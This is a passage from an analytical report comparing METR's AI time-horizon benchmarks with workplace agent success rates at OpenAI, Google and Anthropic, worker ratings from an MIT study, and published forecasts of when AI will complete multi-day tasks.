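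| F | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 hours |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3 hours |

Person A ran about 2.6 times as many agents at once as person G, but his savings factor was 5.5 times as high. People who ran more agents tended to save more time, but agent-hours were a poor measure of how much they saved. Person A wrote detailed plans in advance, which sometimes let agents work alone for one to three hours or more while he started other sessions. He also used a technique that repeatedly feeds an agent the same instructions. Deng warns that this may inflate the number of agents running, because an agent can keep looping without doing real work.

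The highest factor for a single transcript was 196. After two messages from person A, an agent assessed 23 software tools. The model estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes (about 13 hours), or about 34 minutes per tool, so this was another long job that could be divided into smaller tasks.

Deng considers the factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, but they were mostly too high. Staff also used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated human time. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was lower than the calculated factor.

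The factor also covers only the part of the day spent with Claude Code. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings gets 20 hours of work done in 8, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5.

Epoch AI, a research institute, adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long one engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, 41 core contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer worked those hours, and the figure doesn't show that any agent ran that long. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates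 was 2.5 times the lowest, so the choice of model could substantially change how many days reach 24 hours.

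## How to compare benchmark horizons with records from real workplaces

METR's time horizons come from tasks written or selected for a test. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published success rates for work that their employees gave to agents, and researchers at MIT published workers' ratings of AI output on tasks from their occupations. All three sorted the work by how long it would take a person. Compared with METR's horizons, the companies' results look far too low and MIT's far too high, mostly because the sources timed different things and defined success differently.

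### OpenAI's success rates by task length

In November 2026 OpenAI reported how often coding agents had completed the tasks its researchers gave them. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

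EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the estimated rates are for success without human intervention, and that OpenAI had updated its method since its first report in September.

The human times are estimates, not timed attempts. In the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines and sorts records of work, to determine whether tasks had succeeded, and it used the estimated time a human would take as a proxy for difficulty. A model probably made those estimates too, since OpenAI plotted a success rate only if it was based on at least 50 sessions and 50 users. "A human" could mean someone who already knows OpenAI's code or someone who doesn't, so the hours could be staff time or something closer to baseline time.

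OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Suppose 28 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 52 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 35%, but the true rate could be from 28% to 48%.

The September rates included successes with human help, and over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate, with and without help, would be more than 70%. The two reports cover different months and use different methods, so the 70% is only an illustration, but help could plausibly double the success rate.

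An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher may add a remark halfway through a task that was going well, and the task then no longer counts as one the agent completed alone. This can't happen in METR's tests.

Fortune (2026) said the September finding was about tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", which mistakes human time for agent run time.

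### Two horizons from the same record

METR's success curve can convert OpenAI's rates into approximate horizons. The conversion uses the geometric midpoints of the two bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as typical task lengths. These midpoints are one doubling apart, so the slope b is the difference between the log-odds of success in the two bands. The slope was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
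|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's chart would suggest, but the length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

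The calculation is too rough to establish either doubling time, because it fits a curve to only two bands and both 80% horizons lie far below the shorter band. But it does show that a claim about how fast agents improve at work needs to state a success rate.

### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), argues that company records contradict the well-known charts of AI progress. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's, for a single period, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to Naam, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools. (The 16 minutes in the table above match his figure partly by coincidence, since they include no such adjustment.)

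Naam predicts benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for a model's ability. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, so a new model's score can be used to predict its horizon. Naam finds a predicted horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes, or about 8.8 hours, and one 41 times as long as Google's 9 minutes, or about 6.2 hours.

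He accepts that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks, but he thinks they are badly misleading about how capable AI is at work now and how fast that ability is growing. He says OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

The growth rate matters more for a forecast than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the workplace horizon doubled every four months, it would reach today's predicted benchmark level in 20 months, but if it doubled every 19 months, it would take nearly eight years.

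Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but reports that some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

### How much of the gap context could explain

Naam concedes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners. In a small METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies' estimates are in staff time, converting them to baseline time lengthens the workplace horizons and narrows the gap between them and the benchmark horizons.

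| Conversion | OpenAI's 16 minutes become | Remaining gap | Google's 9 minutes become | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33-fold | 9 minutes | 41-fold |
| Multiply by 5 | 80 minutes | 6.6-fold | 45 minutes | 8.2-fold |
| Multiply by 18 | 4.8 hours | 1.8-fold | 2.7 hours | 2.3-fold |
| Add 80 minutes for onboarding | 96 minutes | 5.5-fold | 89 minutes | 4.1-fold |

The conversion requires less extrapolation here than for multi-day tasks, because the ratios come from issues that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. However, the 20-minute issue had a ratio of only 6, so the lower end of the range is more plausible for a 16-minute task. Adjusting for context would then still leave a gap of roughly four- to eightfold.

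The remaining gap could be larger. If OpenAI's estimates already assume someone new to the code, no conversion is needed and the whole gap remains. Model estimates of human time can also be too high, as METR found with its own staff's transcripts. If OpenAI's estimates are twice the true staff time, its 80% horizon is 8 minutes instead of 16.

### Different work and unclear requests

Agents at OpenAI did much better at some kinds of work than others. The rates below come from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's breakdown covers August to mid-October, and some categories are broader than others.

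| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

With the October slope of 0.46, the difference between 79% and 25% is as large as the effect of making a task 39 times as long. So the choice of work alone could produce a gap as large as Naam's. Part of the difference may come from length, if monitoring tasks are usually shorter than coding tasks.

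METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to score. Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Even AI research benchmarks can be unlike the work at a leading lab. METR (2026) thinks agents may solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already heavily optimised.

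Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change over time. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are monitoring, where it succeeds 79% of the time, and half are serving code, where it succeeds 25% of the time. Its overall success rate is 52%. If serving code rises to three quarters of its tasks, the overall rate falls to about 39%, even though the agent is as good as before at both.

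At OpenAI, changes in which tasks people delegate could make the agents' improvement look smaller or larger than it was. Its September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, which would hide some of the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that people may also have got better at choosing what to hand over, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating the October success rate with the March mix of tasks, using the success rate for each kind of work within each length band.

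Unclear or impossible requests shorten the horizon most at high success rates. Suppose an agent can't complete 15% of requests, however short they are, because the request makes no sense or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must complete 94% of the possible ones. On the October slope, the impossible requests divide the 80% horizon by 8, but the 50% horizon by only 1.7. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

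That is a good reason to adjust for such requests, as Naam does for OpenAI. He does not adjust his figure for Google, so the 41-fold gap probably overstates the difference in ability more than the 33-fold gap does. The sensitivity also makes the 50% horizon a better basis for comparing a workplace with a benchmark, because METR selects tasks that people can do and removes or repairs broken ones, while an employee's request may be impossible or flawed.

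### The same code under two standards

A March 2026 METR study shows how much the standard of success matters, because it scored the same AI-written solutions with automatic tests and with reviews by maintainers. Agents running five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the solutions for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers mainly reviewed solutions that had passed the tests, and weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

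METR treated every solution that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 issues, and they found acceptable solutions to only one issue.

Maintainers can also turn down good work. When METR showed them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that an agent with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. The agents' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

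Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers not to penalise agents for not writing their own tests, but the agents had no chance to revise their solutions.

If maintainers' acceptance rate were 24 points below the automatic score at every task length, the 50% horizon on the GPT-5 curve from the first section would fall from 137 minutes to about 38. GPT-5 would need an automatic score of 74% for half its work to be acceptable, and it reaches that score on tasks of about 38 minutes. The horizon would be 3.6 times shorter even though the model's work was the same. GPT-5 would have no 80% horizon, because 80% acceptance would require an automatic score of 104%.

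A constant drop is a crude assumption, because the human solutions in this sample changed about 17 lines on average and nobody has measured the drop on tasks that take days. In METR's earlier test on 18 issues, where the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, none of the agent's work that METR reviewed was acceptable as it stood. This suggests a larger drop on bigger jobs, although the earlier test used only one model and METR's own staff reviewed its work.

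By the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, human code that the projects had already merged passed only 68% of the time, which is a reason for caution about 80% horizons in general. If a company counts a task as successful only when the reviewer has no objections, its employees may not have an 80% horizon either.

The study gives only weak support to Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. But among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was about 4 points a year and not statistically significant.

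It's unclear how much of Naam's gap comes from the standard of success. OpenAI's classifier checked for an established outcome, which could be a passing test for one task and a researcher's acceptance for another. The standard could explain more of the gap if more of the tasks were judged by a researcher's acceptance.

### Measured and extrapolated horizons

Naam's benchmark horizons of 6 to 9 hours are predictions from ECI scores. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Compared with this 4-hour horizon, the gap is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google.

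These smaller gaps aren't necessarily more accurate. By October, employees had newer models than Mythos Preview, so its measured horizon is probably too short for the comparison. Going from 4 to 8.8 hours takes 1.1 doublings, or 5.7 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that progress since late 2024 has been 14 points a year, so 5.7 points is about five months of progress. That is a reasonable allowance for the newer models if the relation between ECI and horizons still holds, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to check this.

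Naam cites a higher extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose chart puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the chart on Anthropic's internal capability index. His figure may refer to 50% success, as most headline horizons do. If so, comparing it with a workplace horizon at 80% success would exaggerate the gap.

Multiplying all the factors would overstate their combined effect because they overlap. Two are enough to remove most of the gap at OpenAI. Adding 80 minutes for onboarding raises its horizon to 96 minutes, and the 4 hours METR measured is only 2.5 times as long. A stricter standard of success or a harder mix of work could easily account for the rest.

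OpenAI's record therefore doesn't show that METR's horizons are wrong for benchmark tasks measured in baseline time. But Naam is right that a manager who reads "nine hours at 80%" as the length of job an agent can reliably do alone will be badly disappointed. METR likewise advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence rather than as decisive.

### Workers' ratings and the one-week horizon

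By contrast, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, estimates that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, and the same rate on one-week tasks in the third quarter of 2025. Across the whole period, the task length at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months.

The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which removed most physical work. They wrote two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of more than 40 models. People with experience of the job then estimated how long the task takes and rated the output from 1 to 9. The preliminary results use more than 17,000 ratings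 of over 3,000 tasks.

A rating of 7 or more counted as success. A 7 means that a manager would find the output "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior quality. Nobody had to use the output, so a mistake that only shows up later wouldn't have lowered the rating.

The study's fitted curves, which pool all the models, show how much depends on this standard.

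| Standard, without edits | Success on one-hour tasks | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 63% | 55 hours |
| Average quality (8 or more) | 52% | 1.9 hours |
| Superior quality (9) | 28% | none in the range studied |

Raising the standard by one step on a nine-point scale lowers success on one-hour tasks by 11 percentage points but divides the 50% horizon by 28. That reduction is nearly as large as Naam's 33-fold gap, and it occurs with the same outputs and raters.

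The horizon moves so much because success hardly depends on task length. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.31. In METR's formula, this is a slope of b = 0.09, about a sixth of GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks. With a slope this shallow, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a very large change in length. In about three quarters of the occupational groups, length had no statistically significant effect, so a horizon for those groups has little meaning.

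A flat curve also makes small gains in success rate look dramatic when they are reported as a doubling time. In this study, success on tasks of a given length rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year, and the horizon doubled every 3.8 months. At OpenAI, success on two- to four-hour tasks rose by 23 points in seven months, but the rough 50% horizon calculated above took longer to double, about 5 months. When two sources have very different slopes, their success rates at the same task length are easier to compare than their horizons.

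The length of the study's "week" is also unclear. The study's chart marks eight hours and one day separately, so its day is apparently 24 hours and its week 168 hours. But a worker who reported that a task takes a week may have meant 40 hours of work. Under either reading, the one-week result falls where the study has few observations, because most of the tasks took between 20 minutes and 10 hours.

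GPT-5 came out in that same third quarter of 2025, and METR first estimated its horizon at 2.3 hours. Even a 40-hour week is 17 times as long. Context can't explain this gap, because the raters knew the job. Their estimates should be closer to staff time, so converting them to baseline time would make the MIT horizon even longer.

The kind of work is a better explanation. A model can write a report or a lesson plan in one go, and a reader can accept it despite weak passages. In METR's long programming tasks, each step depends on earlier ones, and one mistake can make the final test fail. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may reflect how many dependent steps a task requires. Their study is evidence that AI can produce passable text for long office tasks, but not that an agent can run a week-long software project.

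### Anthropic's share of work led by Claude

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figures weight tasks by human working time and rely partly on ratings produced by Claude.

The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% or 35% because it isn't a success rate. Claude can lead a task even if an engineer corrects it several times, but OpenAI's November figures wouldn't count that task as a success. The 26% also doesn't give a horizon, because it isn't broken down by task length.

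Agents that have short horizons when working alone may still speed up research under human supervision. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

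### The sources side by side

| Source | Quantity timed | Who estimated it | Success standard | Human help allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first GPT-5 estimate | Baseline time | Timed baseliners, or researchers where no time existed | Benchmark score | No | 50% at 2.3 hours |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Human time, familiarity unspecified | Probably a model | Classifier's judgement, uncertain cases left out | Yes | Over half of successful 4- to 8-hour tasks had an intervention |
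| OpenAI, November 2026 | Human time, familiarity unspecified | Probably a model | Estimated success without intervention | No | 46% at 2–4 hours, 35% at 4–8 hours |
| Naam, from OpenAI's data | Human time, familiarity unspecified | Probably a model | OpenAI's, adjusted for unclear tasks and tool faults | No | 80% at 16 minutes |
| Naam, from Google's data | Human time, familiarity unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 80% at 9 minutes |
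| Mertens and colleagues | Time the task takes in the occupation | Workers with experience of the job | Minimally sufficient without edits | No | 50% at one week, third quarter of 2025 |
| METR, merge study | None used in the comparison | Not applicable | Maintainer would merge the code | No | 24 points below automatic scores |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Human working time, used as a weight | Partly Claude | Claude completes most of the task | Yes | Claude led 26% of the work |

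## What published multi-day forecasts refer to

Almost every well-known forecast of multi-day AI work measures tasks by human working time, usually the hours a skilled newcomer would need. Readers often mistake this figure for how long an agent will work by itself. The forecasts also differ in how often the AI has to succeed, how much help people may give it and what kind of work it does, so two forecasts given in "weeks" can describe very different systems.

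### Forecasts that extend METR's chart

METR published its first time-horizon chart with a forecast by Kwa and colleagues that in under a decade AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of "software tasks that currently take humans days or weeks". They expected this even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. An error of that size would shift the forecast date by about 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the rate they had measured.

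The days and weeks in the forecast are human baseline time, which METR describes as the time taken by "someone with low or no prior context". The forecast extends the 50% success horizon on software and research tasks that a program can score. "Independently" means without human help and does not refer to how long the agent runs.

Kwa and colleagues also made a more precise forecast, for a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their conclusion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, while their introduction extends the range to mid-2031. They thought models could reach one month in 2027, or even late 2026, if progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, press reports put the best models at about a working week on METR's new task suite. If that figure is a 50% horizon, it is about two doublings short of a month, so models now look more likely to reach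 a month in 2027 than in 2029.

One of their two reasons for choosing a month was an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. His standard isn't limited to software, and it is higher than METR's, which requires the AI to match the baseliners on only half of the tasks.

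The other reason was that new employees begin to finish onboarding after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might likewise learn a project's context and then do work that depends on it. But METR's tasks require little context, so a 167-hour horizon on them wouldn't show that the AI can learn context.

Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecasts for the end of 2026 in the same terms. In January 2026 her median forecast was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and a trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave somewhat under 20 hours. She then added a little because progress seemed to have sped up.

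Seven weeks later she raised the forecast to over 100 hours. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks rated at more than eight hours, four of them reliably and the rest some of the time. Going from the model's 12 hours in February to 100 in December would require a doubling about every 3.3 months.

Cotra counts the working time of a "human expert", meaning an expert in the field who is new to the project. Her 24 hours are three working days, and her 100 hours are two and a half working weeks. The working week (40 hours) reported by the press in November equals the top of her January range and is well short of 100 hours, though METR measured it on a different suite.

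The answer also depends on how precisely the task is specified. Cotra's 100-hour figure applies only to the kind of software task in METR's suite. She thought agents had already passed 100 hours by March on extremely well-specified tasks. Her examples include building a C compiler and porting a large game, which she thought would take people weeks or months. Depending on the tasks, the same generation of agents could have a horizon of 12 hours or more than 100.

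In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that if the trend held, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The weeks again measure human labour, but "a person" could be a newcomer or an employee who knows the project. The date is also consistent with either a 50% or an 80% success rate. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 4 hours for 80%. If both horizons double every four months, the 50% horizon reaches two working weeks around the start of 2027 and the 80% horizon later that year.

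Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic's broader prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. The author puts the chance of this at around 6% and would have liked a more precise definition and intermediate predictions. A forecast of week-long tasks could be one such intermediate prediction if it specified a success rate and a task suite.

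The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters, and has asked them about the 80% horizon. Their answers aren't comparable with Cotra's figures in hours, as the two values for Mythos Preview show.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's target did not initially include a task length.

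In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system able to "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

The days are human time, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the skilled researcher already works on the project. If so, the days are closer to staff time than to METR's baseline time, and a three-day task would be harder than a 24-hour task in METR's suite.

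The definition also does not specify a success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten could arguably "carry out" tasks of a few days. People may help as much as "human direction" allows, and someone has to define the task for the system first. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI says it reached the goal by its own measurements, but the longest tasks whose results it discusses would take a person four to eight hours, at most one working day. The company mentions human supervision for the automated researcher of March 2028 but no task length, so nobody can place that target on METR's chart.

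### The AI Futures Project's one-year horizon

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses task length as a threshold for another event, the automation of coding. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One method was to decide what horizon and success rate such an AI would need on METR's tasks, and then to extend METR's trend to that horizon.

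The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) kept this approach with a new milestone, the "Automated Coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The paper describes the matching horizon as a guess. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years.

Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from three years to one by the next update. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives only a brief reason, "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". He may have found the model more useful for real coding than he expected from its horizon, which would make a shorter horizon seem enough to replace engineers. The update also mentions how quickly coding agents had spread, noting that Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. None of this measures the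 horizon that a coding staff's work requires.

The update doesn't convert the year into hours. METR counts a year of one person's labour as about 2,000 hours, while a calendar year has 8,760. METR's convention is the natural reading because the model extends METR's trend.

How much the requirement matters depends on the shape of that trend. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 4 hours, METR's figure for Mythos Preview. In one column every doubling takes four months, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

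| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 22 months | 17 months |
| One year (2,004 hours) | 9.0 | 36 months | 24 months |
| Three years (6,012 hours) | 10.6 | 42 months | 27 months |
| 100 years (200,400 hours) | 15.6 | 62 months | 32 months |

On these assumptions, cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the Automated Coder forward by six months if the doubling time stays constant and by about two months if it shrinks. Kokotajlo's median date moved earlier by roughly a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so other changes must explain most of the shift. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 1.5 months on every doubling.

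The group prefers a trend with shrinking doubling times because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. In the shrinking column, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total.

According to the author's note for METR, this is a good argument, but there is little data on how quickly the doubling time will shrink, and changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. In December, Kokotajlo calculated that a steady trend would delay his own date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months. He also thought a steady trend might call for a different horizon requirement, because it would change what he took a horizon to mean.

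Cotra has another reason to think the last few doublings might come quickly. Hardly any job seems to her inherently a year long, and most large software projects look more like collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could divide up projects of any size, so a one-year horizon would follow soon after a two-week one.

She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. A colleague of hers suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Under that rule, a one-year task would take even a large team a year.

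### The gap between benchmarks and real work

An 80% success rate on METR's tasks doesn't mean an 80% success rate at an AI company, where requests are less clear and the work depends on context. AI 2027, the 2025 forecast, explicitly accounted for this difference in its second method. It started from an AI that had nearly reached the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and estimated how much longer it would take to build one that could handle real work.

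The December model's outline has no such separate step, although its authors accept that benchmarks are "only a proxy for real-world abilities". Any allowance for the gap has to be in the required horizon or in the forecasters' manual adjustments to the model's results. Eli Lifland, another author, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short.

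The one-year requirement makes more sense as such an allowance. Few coding jobs at a company take one person a year, so an AI could replace the staff without ever doing a job that long. Suppose horizons at work are one-thirtieth as long as on METR's tasks, roughly the gap Naam finds for OpenAI. An AI with a 2,000-hour benchmark horizon could then do jobs of about 67 hours, or eight working days, at the same success rate.

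A fixed requirement corrects for the gap only if the gap stays the same. If the gap grew from 30-fold to 300-fold in the meantime, the same AI would manage less than a day's work, and the company would still need its engineers. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that the gap is stable. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both.

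Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. Neither side has strong evidence, because even the messier tasks in METR's suite came with a scoring program, and Naam's comparison of workplace and benchmark trends covers only four months, from June to October 2026.

Naam describes the forecasts as predicting that AIs will soon "autonomously accomplish tasks that would take humans years", and he correctly treats the years as human time. But the AI Futures Project means years on METR's tasks, at 80% success, so a much shorter horizon at OpenAI doesn't by itself contradict its forecast. It would if the gap between the two horizons kept growing, or if companies still needed their programmers once the benchmark horizon had reached a year.

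### Forecasts that no longer depend on task length

The AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

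Their simplest uplift model assumes that the speedup beyond normal speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Under these assumptions, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Uplift is measured on real work, so it needs no conversion from a benchmark. But much of the evidence for it is self-reported by engineers, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift factor of 4 in an April survey, while METR's later trial found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low.

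*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines all three methods, with some adjustments by hand, and gives median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). It also clarifies that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that earlier forecasts had left vague.

In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

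METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

Their simple estimates extend trends in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), the speedup that staff report, and the share of Anthropic's research that is automated. Most give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, when restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives a median of February 2027.

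None of the simple estimates measures task length, so a headline such as "AI will do year-long tasks in 2027" would add a claim that isn't in the November forecast. METR's horizons may still influence the full model, because the August version used them as one of its three methods.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. He points out that people who compare "timelines" are often forecasting different events, such as an AI's first display of a capability, its effects on the physical world or the moment people lose control.

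The table compares the main forecasts.

| Forecast | What it counts | Whose time | Success rate | Human help | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 167 hours of labour | Skilled newcomer | 50% | None | Automatically scored software and research tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours of labour | Skilled newcomer | 50% | None | Software tasks like METR's |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours of labour | Skilled newcomer | 50% | None | Software tasks like METR's |
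| Anthropic, June 2026 | Weeks of labour | "A person" | Probably 50%, if it extends METR's main trend | Probably none, for the same reason | Probably software |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A few days of labour | Skilled researcher, familiarity unspecified | Unspecified | Human direction | Well-defined research tasks |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), early 2026 | One year of labour, as a threshold | Skilled newcomer | 80% | None | METR's tasks, standing in for all coding at an AI company |
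| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | No task length | Not applicable | Not applicable | None needed once the milestone arrives | All AI research |

### How human time turns into running time

The usual misreading can come from a small change in wording, such as when "agents can independently complete tasks that take people weeks" becomes "agents can work independently for weeks". This changes what the weeks refer to, from the time people need for the tasks to the time the agent spends working.

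Banyan Hill makes this change in its investment newsletter. It introduces METR's chart with the question "How long can it keep working before it starts making mistakes?" and then says METR measured exactly this.

An example in the same article shows why this is wrong. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, said that AI agents were finishing work in "hours or days" that once took teams of finance professionals weeks or months. The weeks and months are human time, and the hours and days are agent run time. Agents that take over longer human projects may therefore never need to run for weeks.

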